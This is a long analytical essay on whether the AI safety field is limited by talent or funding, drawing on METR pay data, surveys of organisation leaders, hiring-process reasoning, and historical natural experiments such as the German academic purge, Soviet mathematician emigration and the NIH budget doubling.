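Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. Around the time of the first two adverts, METR advertised another technical post at up to $555,000, so $503,000 is not a record. Advertised ranges may also differ from what people earn. And METR's early adverts had no closing date, so a post may still be open only because METR is always willing to consider good applicants.

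In the 2026 advert, METR was also hiring mainly for a group that builds and runs its tests, rather than for research scientists. That work depends more on software engineering and running experiments than on devising new research. A donor who heard about the $503,000 salary and paid to train more theorists might not fill any of these posts.

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, has also appealed for researchers, but its vacancies are harder to interpret. Governments cannot easily match company pay, and some public posts are open only to citizens or people who can get security clearance. A government post may stay unfilled more because of these limits than because good researchers are scarce.

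### Safety pay and the rest of AI

Applying Blank and Stigler's test requires comparing safety researchers with people who could do similar work elsewhere. For METR, those are mostly staff at the leading AI companies. METR promises on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those companies, but its president, Chris Painter, points out that its staff get no company shares.

For a few people, the difference in pay is enormous. In 2025 Meta offered some AI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million, which Zvi discussed in *AI #122*. That is about 200 years of pay at the top of METR's range. Almost nobody gets such an offer, so it is a poor guide to what a typical safety researcher gives up. But the best researchers may matter most to a safety organisation, and companies are also most likely to pursue them.

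Companies offer researchers early access to AI models as well as money. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) describes colleagues leaving universities for companies where they can use models months ahead of the public ones. At OpenAI, the median researcher gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human labour. A non-profit that matched a company's salary could still be unable to offer the same access to AI.

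METR's rising pay could therefore reflect growing demand for safety research, or it could be what METR has to pay to keep people from going to AI companies, even if safety organisations wanted no more staff than before. METR has a shortage in both cases, but in the second, training safety researchers may not ease it much, since many of them would also leave for companies.

If pay has also risen for safety work that AI companies have little other use for, such as some kinds of theory or the drafting of laws, the demand probably comes from within the field. If pay has risen only for people who can run experiments on large models, the companies are probably responsible for the rise.

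Where new staff come from also matters, because hiring someone from another safety group leaves a vacancy there. METR says only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic recognised about half the names on its staff list as people who had been in or around the field for years, either working on projects or looking for them. These accounts could both be true, since METR may have hired few people from other safety jobs while still recruiting mostly from those who already cared about the problem.

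### Rejected applicants beside empty posts

One safety organisation received 670 applications for a single post running special projects. Others get hundreds for each vacancy and still leave posts empty for months. Some fellowships reject nearly everyone who applies but don't fill all their places. Either few of these applicants are good enough, or organisations are failing to hire good people who apply.

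Most applicants may not meet a post's narrow requirements. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* advert, with pay of $328,000 to $579,000, requires at least seven years of relevant experience and asks for deep knowledge of Amazon's cloud services, practice at fixing security flaws in large systems, and the ability to write production software. The person hired might also need to be in Berkeley three to five days a week. Policy posts can be just as restrictive because many require being in Washington or Brussels.

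A job with several requirements can attract many applicants but few suitable ones. If a job has four unrelated requirements and one applicant in five meets any given one, only one in 625 meets all four, so 670 applications would yield about one suitable person. In practice, applicants who meet one requirement tend to be more likely to meet the others, so the number of suitable people is higher, but it can still be small.

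Alternatively, employers may be asking for more than the job needs. If the requirements are necessary, people hired without one of them should do worse. One organisation found that candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in trial work, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled. This is one case, but it suggests that at least some employers look for the wrong things on a CV. Some people who hire for the field also describe screening applicants by the events they have attended or the vocabulary they use, which mostly tests whether they already belong to the AI safety community.

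Employers may reject good people by mistake. In some hiring rounds a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each CV, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Some applicants now use AI to tailor their CVs so closely to an advert that they cannot discuss the experience they listed when interviewed.

Noise in hiring explains why good people get rejected, but it doesn't by itself explain why posts stay empty, since an employer who picks the wrong person still fills the post. If noise is the main problem, many rejected applicants should do well in similar jobs elsewhere. Organisations could check this by following up applicants who narrowly missed out. If those applicants do as well as the people hired, either the selection is close to random or the standard is higher than it needs to be.

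An employer that can't reliably tell good candidates from bad ones can end up leaving a post empty if a bad hire would do a lot of damage. Suppose 12 of 30 finalists would be good at the job. A work trial passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the others, so about ten good people and four bad ones pass. Someone who passes has a 73% chance of being good. If a bad hire does three times as much harm as a good hire does good, the employer should hire only when that chance is above 75%. It will therefore turn down all 30 finalists, including the 12 who could do the job.

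A second trial, equally accurate and independent of the first, would raise the chance to 91%, and the post could be filled. This would justify some of the field's long hiring processes. METR, for example, may use coding tests, take-home work, several interviews and a paid trial of about two days.

Whether employers are too cautious depends on whether a bad hire is really so costly. If a bad hire lost only as much as a good hire gained, a 50% chance of a good hire would be enough, and the employer in the example should have hired someone after the first trial. Leaving a post empty also has a cost. One experienced professional went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. If a good person in that post did work worth $300,000 a year, the delay cost $200,000. Some experienced professionals trying to enter the field say employers openly prefer an empty post to the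 risk of a bad hire, and it isn't clear that those employers have counted the cost of leaving the post empty.

Fixed-term contracts would help test the explanation, since they make a bad hire easier to undo. If employers rationally fear bad hires, they should accept more people for six-month posts than for permanent ones. If they don't, their standard probably has another cause.

**Scarce supervision.** A good applicant may need guidance that nobody has time to give. MATS found in its interviews that a lack of senior researchers makes organisations extremely selective, because they have to choose people who can already work alone. This is sensible for each employer, but the field loses people who could have become good researchers. If organisations with plenty of experienced staff are just as reluctant to accept less experienced applicants, scarce supervision is probably not the reason.

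These explanations fit some posts better than others. Narrow requirements plausibly explain why METR has had difficulty hiring security engineers, while scarce supervision is a more plausible explanation for posts open to recent graduates. Noise probably affects almost every post with hundreds of applicants. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who at first sight looked ready for the next stage. This is evidence against the claim that nobody suitable applies, although candidates who look suitable on paper may still do poorly in a trial.

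There is less direct evidence that employers set the standard too high, partly because they usually never learn what became of the people they rejected. The most convincing test would be for several organisations to hire a random selection of applicants from just below their usual standard and, a year later, compare their work with that of recruits from just above it. Until someone does this, an unfilled post is good evidence that an employer has not found the person it wants, but weaker evidence that no such person applied.

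| Signal | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rises faster than in comparable jobs | Demand is growing faster than supply | AI companies are competing for the same people; one funder has become enthusiastic |
| Pay is high but not rising | Employers value these skills | The skills are expensive in every industry; the job is in a costly city |
| Posts stay open for months | Employers can't find suitable people at that pay | The advert never closes; hiring is slow; a rise for all existing staff would cost too much |
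| An employer pays referral bonuses or exceeds its usual pay range | Good candidates are expensive to find | Rivals do the same; the employer has money to spare |
| A programme accepts under 3% of applicants | Many people want to enter the field | The same people apply to many programmes; AI makes applying easy |
| Few finalists compete for each post, or places stay empty | Few applicants meet the standard | Early screening removed good people; the standard is too high; nobody has time to supervise |
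| Rejected applicants do well in similar jobs | Selection is noisy or the standard is too high | They gained experience after the rejection; the other jobs were easier |

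## Asking organisations what they lack

Vacancies don't show how much an employer would give up to fill them, so several groups have tried to find out by asking. Some asked managers to put a dollar value on their staff, an attempt to measure this shadow price directly. Others held long interviews about which people are hardest to find.

### The price of a recent hire

80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of effective altruist organisations in two successive summers, mostly at a gathering in Oakland. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) had 38 respondents and the *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) had 37, though many skipped questions. The 2018 survey asked leaders how much money they would need to receive today to be indifferent to a typical recent hire having to stop working, for them or anyone else, for the next three years.

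| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 |
| Senior hire, median | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Senior hire, average | $8,200,000 | $7,400,000 |
| Senior hire, 90th percentile | $19,000,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th percentile | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, average | $1,300,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Junior hire, 90th percentile | $1,000,000 | $3,210,000 |

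The median sums are much higher than a typical year's salary, but the answers are very noisy. In one year, the median for senior staff tripled while the average fell. The wording had also changed. The 2017 question was about a person being unavailable to hire for another three years.

The figures also provide little information about researchers. Typical junior hires included events organisers, administrators and web developers, and typical senior ones included directors of operations. Only five of the 37 respondents in 2018 came from organisations working mainly on AI.

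That year 80,000 Hours also asked a question closer to the claim about AI risk and pandemics: how much should Open Philanthropy pay to add one suitable person to the community? The median answer was $2.5 million for someone able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older research non-profit. It was $950,000 for someone able to do policy research on biological catastrophes at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. But only 18 people answered. Some may have assumed the money would come from that year's grants for similar work, while others may have assumed it would otherwise go to global health in thirty years.

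The gap between people and money looked much smaller when 80,000 Hours asked about it differently. In 2017, the median respondent thought that doubling their organisation's funding for three years would let it do 28% more good, and that doubling its pool of good applicants would let it do 40% more. These answers still don't identify the bottleneck, because nobody said what it would cost to double the pool. One respondent guessed that raising salaries by 50% might increase hiring by about 10% and would add about 30% to total costs.

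### Why a valued employee is no reason to hire another

The dollar figures compare the value of an employee with the value of extra money to the same organisation. An organisation that can raise all the money it needs gains little from another donation, so it may name a very large sum even if the employee is only moderately useful. Respondents could have imagined giving the money to a needier group, but a follow-up by 80,000 Hours in October 2018 suggests that they often overlooked this option.

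The question was also about someone the organisation had already found, trained and come to trust. To replace that person, the organisation would have to do all of that again, and might not succeed. After its 2018 recruitment round, Open Philanthropy usually couldn't tell who would suit the job until about two months into an in-person trial.

A hypothetical organisation has a junior employee who is worth $450,000 to it over three years, after salary. Finding another would take a year and use $100,000 of senior staff time. There is a 60% chance that the new person works out and gives two good years, worth $300,000, and a 40% chance of a bad hire that costs $200,000 to put right. The expected gain from hiring is $180,000 minus $80,000 minus $100,000, which is zero. The organisation would therefore be right not to advertise for a second junior employee, even though it would also be right to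 refuse $400,000 to part with the one it has.

Managers' time can also make small differences in ability look very large. 80,000 Hours' *Recap* (2019) gives an invented example of three candidates whose work would be worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and who would each take up $100,000 of a manager's time. The first adds a net $50,000, the second $10,000 and the third nothing. The first candidate's work is worth only 36% more than the second's, but the net gain is five times as large. An organisation in this position might value its last hire highly and still turn down most people who could do the job.

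Respondents may also have been wrong. 80,000 Hours thought most had answered after a couple of minutes. It is easier to picture losing a colleague than to picture how everyone would adjust or what else the money could do, so respondents may have overestimated a colleague's value. They may also have underestimated it, since a junior employee may one day become a manager who makes it possible to hire others. The person who wrote the question later said that "the framing we chose was probably a mistake".

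One commenter thought these explanations strengthened the case for donating, because new staff are expensive to find and train and a donor imposes none of those costs. 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation still faces those costs if it spends the donation on new staff. The commenter answered that organisations often spend donations on other things, such as higher pay or grants to other groups. A graduate choosing between a job and donating therefore needs to know how the organisation would spend its next donation, which the survey didn't ask.

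Later surveyors improved the question. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 leaders estimated how much money would make up for hiring their second-choice candidate and for leaving the post empty. On average, they considered an empty junior post as bad as losing $272,222 and a second-choice junior hire as bad as losing $88,737. For senior posts, the averages were $1,450,000 and $455,278. By these estimates, the second choice would have replaced about two thirds of the first choice's value at both levels.

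Respondents valued a second-choice junior hire at a median of $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be close to what a hire costs. If so, an organisation whose favourite junior candidate says no may do just as well leaving the post empty. But these respondents mostly worked on building the effective altruism movement, and some found the questions too difficult, so the numbers may not apply to AI safety.

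### Too few people to supervise

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, but didn't ask any of them for a price. It used its own knowledge of the field to choose organisations of several kinds, including AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. John Teichman did all the interviews and wrote up the findings as overall impressions, with almost no figures for how many people said what.

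Teichman's main conclusion was that there are plenty of talented beginners but too few experienced researchers to direct them. Each experienced researcher can guide only so many people before quality suffers, and more money doesn't help a group whose senior staff are fully occupied.

This shortage makes employers very selective, and they rely heavily on personal recommendations. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or praise from a researcher whose judgement they know. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. Fellowships are useful partly because a supervisor can watch someone work for three months, though even that is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close direction. Because supervisors are scarce, an able newcomer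 can miss out on both supervision and a trusted reference.

The problem isn't universal. Some larger organisations had enough senior staff to take on more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

MATS sorts researchers into three types:

- **Iterators** run experiments quickly within an existing line of research and learn from the results.
- **Connectors** come up with new lines of research, often by linking theory to experiments.
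- **Amplifiers** know enough to be useful researchers but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

The types come from an earlier round of 31 interviews, which yams and Jones (2024) described for MATS in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. Safety teams at AI companies and groups with fewer than ten staff then mostly wanted Iterators. Groups with 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first, because their founders could no longer manage everyone. Hardly anyone wanted Connectors, since most small groups existed to pursue an idea their founder already had.

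In the earlier round, yams and Jones set out to check the common claim that AI safety lacks research leaders. They found it partly true, mainly of medium-sized groups. By late 2025, the main finding was a shortage of senior researchers. Iterators were still the most sought after, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments.

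This change is consistent with training programmes having produced beginners faster than the field could produce supervisors. But different people did the two sets of interviews, and the second covered more kinds of organisation, so some of the change may come from those differences. MATS also never formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up.

Lists of wanted staff can also mislead. One of the 2024 authors said that interviewees typically asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. By headcount, such an organisation mostly lacks Iterators, but it couldn't use them without the managers. The author thought many lines of research could each absorb more than 100 Iterators if they had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. The author estimated that a new manager makes room for five to ten more researchers, and is worth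 2.5 to 5 of them if the organisation could not otherwise have hired those people.

A member of Anthropic's team studying the inner workings of AI models wrote in response that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire, and that a lack of them would probably limit its growth. The team wanted someone with research or engineering experience, skill at managing people and enthusiasm for its research. The 2024 author predicted that Anthropic would relax these requirements if the shortage became serious. Google DeepMind had already split the job between people who managed staff and people who led the research. A shortage of supervisors may therefore result partly from expecting one person to do both.

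### The case for generalists

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for people entering AI safety, argued that a lack of generalists limits the field most. They based this argument, published as *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, 2026), on two years of running such programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. Besides programme managers and other generalists, they listed founders, communications staff, chiefs of staff and senior operations people as hard to find.

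They reported that adverts for research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while many other posts attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer are qualified. They also counted about seven fellowships for non-research work, with around 300 fellows in 2026, compared with at least 2,000 in research fellowships.

The second comparison is less striking than it looks. By their own account, a few hundred people do such work in AI safety and a few thousand do research, a ratio of perhaps ten to one. Research fellows outnumber the others by seven or eight to one, so training is no more skewed towards research than the jobs are. The programmes for people who build up the field lead to only five to ten such hires a year, which is more telling.

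The figure of none to five applicants depends on what counts as qualified. Topaz and colleagues required strong commitment to the mission, general competence and a good knowledge of AI safety. Their examples of non-research hiring were mainly posts that needed more knowledge than an introductory course provides, so the choice of posts explains some of the scarcity. They also didn't name the organisations, so readers can't check the figure.

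They distinguish two kinds of operations work to explain why none of the hundreds of other applicants would do. An accountant or lawyer can usually come from outside the field, but they argue that someone who runs a research programme needs to know the field well enough to spot opportunities an outsider would miss. When others object that research fellowships could supply generalists as a by-product, they answer that this rarely happens and that the fellowships are better at turning undecided people into researchers. Asked whether training generalists takes too long if advanced AI arrives soon, they reply that motivated junior people learn quickly.

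That last reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If junior people can learn the work quickly, employers could hire promising applicants who lack knowledge of the field and train them on the job. The shortage would last only if something stopped employers from doing this, and an obvious possibility is a lack of experienced people to do the training.

They also say they aren't claiming generalists matter more than researchers, only that generalists are the "binding constraint". But their evidence that generalists are harder to find suggests a shortage, which isn't the same as a binding constraint. They come close to the stronger claim when they say that there are more good, usable ideas than people to carry them out, and that extra researchers now add less, especially outside the top 10%. This may well be right, but they state it as a belief and give no examples of unused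 ideas.

Other surveys give them some support. For its *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders in AI safety about hiring. They found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI, none of which is a type of technical researcher. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on talks with more than ten hiring managers, emphasises seniority instead. The managers wanted people who could lead work without guidance in engineering, research, communications and policy.

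*AI safety is maturing* (2026), a smaller study, also suggests that the main shortage is of experience. It rests on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written answer, mostly from groups doing governance work or building up the field. Interviewees thought there were plenty of motivated junior generalists but too few people with years of experience running things elsewhere. Several said that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no background in the field and was very pleased with the result.

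This contradicts the idea that generalists must already know the field well. If this is right, many more than five of those hundreds of applicants might be suitable. But interviewees disagreed about research managers, and one leader said their organisation had no such shortage after filling its last operations post through a referral.

A reader who runs a career bootcamp was surprised to hear of a shortage, because many experienced generalists on the course wanted to work on AI safety. In a follow-up, *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 18 professionals described trying to enter the field. They had an average of about 15 years' experience, and seven no longer felt able to keep trying. Some may have been unsuitable. Still, employers report a shortage while experienced people can't get in, and poor matching explains that more easily than a lack of people does.

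The dispute between researchers and generalists is also partly about labels. MATS calls a person who manages a research team an Amplifier, while Kairos might call the same person a generalist. Ryan Kidd of MATS said on the podcast Into AI Safety that finding more Amplifiers is an easy way to build the field. MATS, BlueDot and Kairos could all be describing a shortage of people who can take responsibility for other people's work.

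### How far to trust the answers

The interviews and surveys about AI safety each involve between about seven and 38 people. Their results can't simply be added together, because the field is small and the same leaders may have answered several times. Most interviewees are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how much the samples overlap. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* says that important knowledge about hiring is either unwritten or in unpublished documents that people pass around at conferences.

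Nearly everyone asking the questions also has a stake in the answers. Kairos and Constellation announced a three-month programme for generalists in the same post that described the shortage, and Kairos has since advertised ten posts of its own. BlueDot concluded that the biggest obstacle for capable people is a lack of knowledge of the field, and recommended its own free course. *AI safety is maturing* was written by generalists who were looking for a way in, and said so. None of this shows that they are wrong. People who run programmes see a lot of hiring, and someone who believes there is a shortage might well start a programme to fix it.

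MATS trains junior researchers, so it has a strong incentive to report that employers need more of them. Its main finding deserves more trust because it reported a shortage of supervisors instead. MATS has less reason to doubt that fellowships are the best way to identify good candidates, so its claims about that need more checking.

Job adverts offer a partial check that doesn't depend on opinion. In June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight organisations. Of those posts, 6% were open to people early in their careers and 46% had senior titles. This fits the view that experience is scarce, though adverts leave out jobs that employers fill through personal contacts.

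The evidence on governance is much thinner. yams and Jones left governance organisations out of their analysis because they had too few interviews with them, and Teichman had only a few. Teichman's governance interviewees mostly wanted people who had worked in government and knew how agencies and legislatures operate, which is difficult to learn from reading. That is plausible, but it rests on a handful of conversations, and conclusions about technical research shouldn't be assumed to apply to governance.

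Asking existing organisations also reveals little about what new ones would need. A commenter on the 2024 interviews compared asking organisations how many Connectors they want to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Each company needs only one, so an economy could have a serious shortage of people able to start companies without any existing company reporting it.

### A better questionnaire

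In 2019, 80,000 Hours drafted a new version of its question, in which a genie offers a manager either a new applicant or a sum of money for any organisations the manager chooses. The applicant would be better than the next-best candidate by the same margin as the manager's last hire had seemed to be when they applied. This version fixes two faults by asking about a future hire and letting the money go wherever it would do the most good. But it doesn't compare researchers with other kinds of staff, and the imaginary applicant is hard to picture.

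A more useful question would offer a real person, a manager and money, all at about the same cost:

> Think of the best candidate you turned down the last time you hired a researcher. A funder will give you one of the following for two years. Which would you choose?
>
> - That candidate, at the funder's expense.
> - A research manager as good as the best one you have now, at the funder's expense.
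> - $600,000, to spend as you like or give to any other organisation.

The manager should write down the candidate's name, even if nobody else sees it, to help them think of an actual person. The interviewer can then raise or lower the sum until the manager finds it hard to choose. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year and the manager would take $200,000 instead of the candidate, another researcher of that standard is worth much less than the $300,000. If the manager would refuse $2 million, researchers are much more likely to be the bottleneck, unless the manager values the research manager even more.

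Inputs can be worth more together than separately, so the interviewer should also offer the candidate and the research manager as a pair. Suppose someone values the candidate alone at $100,000, the research manager alone at $500,000 and the two together at $1.5 million. The candidate is then worth $1 million with a manager, ten times as much as without one, and a funder who paid only for researchers would miss most of that value.

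Asking who would supervise the candidate, and what the candidate would work on for the first six months, would also help to expose careless answers. A manager who can't answer probably isn't ready to use another researcher. Whoever runs the survey should also ask which respondents are recruiting or run a training programme, and publish their answers separately from the others'. The sample should include governance groups. It should also include organisations with no vacancies, which may have stopped advertising because they have nobody to supervise new staff.

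A funder could get more honest answers by telling respondents that it will pick one of them at random and provide what they chose. With 30 respondents, each would have a one in 30 chance of getting what they asked for. If their choices cost $600,000 on average, the exercise would cost little more than one of the two-year posts it is meant to assess.

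## Checking whether more researchers have meant more progress

Managers can only guess what another researcher would add, but there are some past cases where a field gained or lost researchers. If researchers were the bottleneck in that field, progress should have sped up after the gains and slowed down after the losses.

Comparing the number of researchers with the number of discoveries isn't enough to show that more researchers cause more progress, because researchers move into fields that are already doing well. Many biologists took up gene editing after the CRISPR technique proved to work, so the numbers of researchers and discoveries would have risen together even if the newcomers had contributed nothing. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a purge or the collapse of a state changes the supply of researchers or money for reasons unrelated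 to how promising the research is.

### Scientists lost in Germany

In April 1933, 67 days after taking power, the Nazi government ordered the removal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university staff. More than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. The losses varied by department, from many people to none. During the war, Allied bombs destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others.

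*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these two events to compare the value of scientists with that of buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced it by 0.05. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists reduced their output even in the long run.

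*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) summarises related research on why the damage lasted. The professors who stayed didn't become less productive, but their departments hired weaker people afterwards, and doctoral students there had less successful careers. Much of a senior scientist's value therefore seems to lie in choosing and training successors. This fits what MATS heard from AI safety organisations about their lack of supervisors.

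*War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) similarly attributes the fall in Ukrainian research since the war began mainly to the loss of people rather than buildings.

These results don't quite show that people were the bottleneck, because replacing 10% of the staff may not cost the same as replacing 10% of the buildings. If replacing the buildings cost a quarter as much, a dollar spent on either would have restored the same amount of output in the short run. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, also point out that basic laboratory equipment is easy to buy again, which helps explain why bombed departments recovered. Some modern research depends on things that are much harder to replace, such as an AI safety researcher's access to a company's unreleased model.

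The purge also removed established academics, so it says more about losing experienced people than about adding beginners.

### Chemists who brought others into their fields

Twenty-six of the chemists dismissed from German and Austrian universities went on to work in the United States. Moser and colleagues checked whether American inventors then became more active in the émigrés' fields. They compared 60 classes of technology in which émigrés held American patents with 106 in which only other German or Austrian academic chemists did.

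In the émigrés' classes, American inventors averaged 149 patents per class each year before 1933 and 287 afterwards. In the other classes, the average rose from 218 to 249. These counts leave out the émigrés' own patents. After allowing for other differences, such as the age of each technology, Moser and colleagues estimated that the émigrés' arrival increased American patenting in their fields by at least 31%.

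This estimate would be too high if émigrés had picked fields that were about to grow anyway. To check this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to choose a subject for its prospects in America. The estimate rose to 71%, possibly because anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of some of the most promising work. The chemical company DuPont, for instance, turned down Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

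The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate became smaller and less precise when Moser and colleagues assumed that each class would have continued along its earlier trend. But the two groups' trends hardly differed before 1933, and the classes with more émigré patents had larger gains, so the émigrés probably made a difference.

The increase came from people who were new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors who already worked in the fields did not become more productive. In effect, a few experienced chemists had made it possible for many others to do useful work. But this took time, and the gap between the two groups of classes was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s, at least 17 years after the first dismissals. Patent records can't show what the newcomers would have done otherwise, so the gain to society may have been smaller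 than the gain to chemistry.

### Mathematicians who took others' places

A later wave of émigrés had a very different effect. After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of its mathematicians moved abroad, 336 of them to the United States. Between 1992 and 2008, the average émigré in America published 20 more papers than the average American mathematician. The émigrés also knew things that Americans didn't. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years. When he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, about it, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

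Soviet and American mathematicians had developed different specialties during decades of isolation. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans who suddenly had many new rivals with Americans who had few. They used each group's publication record up to 1991 to predict how much it would publish from 1992 to 1999.

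| Papers per year, 1992–1999 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Americans whose work was most like Soviet work | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Quarter whose work was least like Soviet work | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The Americans with the most new rivals published about 1,000 fewer papers a year than predicted. Even with the émigrés' papers included, the total was slightly below the prediction. Over the longer period to 2008, it was slightly above. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

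Borjas and Doran attribute this mainly to the limited number of jobs. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time mathematicians with doctorates at American universities that award PhDs rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and at the leading universities it fell. An émigré who got a post therefore usually took one that would otherwise have gone to an American. Some of the displaced Americans moved to less prominent universities, where they often had to teach more, and others left for jobs such as financial analysis on Wall Street. Young mathematicians without permanent posts were especially likely to move.

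The émigrés' teaching didn't make up for this. Their doctoral students later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but only about 3% of students had an émigré adviser. Students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style topics did worse than before, and there were enough of them to make the overall effect on students slightly negative.

Borjas and Doran's totals may still understate what the émigrés contributed. They include only the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990, so they leave out anyone who later entered the field because of the émigrés. In chemistry, the whole gain came from people new to the émigrés' fields. Mathematicians also compete for limited space in journals, so the number of papers might stay the same even if the papers got better. Citations rose a little more than predicted, but this too could be chance.

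### What happens when a leading scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examines how much a single outstanding researcher contributes to other people's work, which large migrations don't show. It covers 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, with an average of 47 coauthors each. After the death, these coauthors' quality-adjusted output was 5–8% lower than that of similar scientists whose eminent coauthors had lived, and the drop lasted. If all 47 were equally productive, the loss would equal the work of two to four of them, in addition to the dead scientist's own.

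The coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas. Their output fell most if they worked on topics close to the dead scientist's. It fell no further if the scientist had been well connected to the main government funder, which suggests that contacts were not the main benefit they had lost.

A leading scientist can also hold a field back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 3,076 small fields in which 452 eminent scientists had been working shortly before they died. After the deaths, the number of papers by their former coauthors fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because the coauthors had written only about 11% of the papers, the total rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

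Much of the new work came from people outside the field, who drew on different earlier research. Their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. These outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier because they didn't want to challenge a famous figure. The scientists who died don't appear to have used their influence over grants or journals to keep them out.

This is another reason to be cautious about asking managers what a senior colleague is worth. A manager can easily see how much the colleague helps others, but not the research that outsiders never started because the colleague was there. In AI safety, where many small groups exist to pursue their founder's idea, a few senior researchers may strongly influence which approaches others try. But the 2019 study warns against applying its results to sciences that are structured differently, including those with very small teams, such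 as pure mathematics.

### Doubling a research budget in five years

Funders can add money faster than they can add experienced researchers. Between 1998 and 2003, the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its main funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Adjusted for rising research costs, the increase was 66%.

*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) reports that, with the extra money, the number of research grants rose by 47% and their average size by 23% after inflation. Applications rose by 43%, so an applicant's chance of success hardly changed. Universities also admitted 23% more doctoral students in biomedical subjects.

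It is less clear that research sped up. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing steadily, but not much faster than before. Biology and medicine's share of American scientific papers didn't rise either, although these fields were getting a larger share of basic research funding.

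Hur and colleagues compared surveys of postdoctoral researchers from before and during the increase. They found that postdocs stayed in their temporary posts longer but showed no significant change in how much each published. The money may still have raised total output, since more postdocs each publishing as much as before would produce more papers. The last survey was also in 2003, when many of the new projects had barely begun. More importantly, nobody can observe what American medical research would have produced without the doubling, so this evidence is weaker than that from the migrations.

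The damage after 2003 is easier to see. The government stopped increasing the NIH's budget just as the people drawn in by earlier increases were looking for permanent posts. By 2007, inflation had left the budget worth 6.6% less than in 2004. The NIH cut the number of new grants by 20% between 2003 and 2006, yet applications kept rising because researchers applied repeatedly to improve their chances. By 2007, successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for every grant they won, which took time away from research.

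Freeman and Van Reenen argue that young researchers were harmed most, and that steady growth would have been better than a surge. When funding grows quickly, laboratories hire students and postdocs because they are the easiest to add. A few years later, those people need posts and grants of their own. If a field takes on 100 extra doctoral students in each of five years and then stops growing, it has 500 extra people looking for careers and no new posts for them.

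Some of the extra money may also go into higher pay for researchers who would have worked anyway. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that government research spending raised American scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields, because the number of scientists responds little to pay. Goolsbee estimated that studies that ignore this wage effect overstate the effectiveness of research spending by 30 to 50%.

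For example, a funder might add $20 million a year to a field that employs 1,000 researchers at $100,000 each. If competition for staff pushes pay up by 10%, raises for the existing researchers use up $10 million. The other $10 million pays for about 91 new researchers at $110,000 each. The budget has grown by 20%, but the number of researchers has grown by only 9%.

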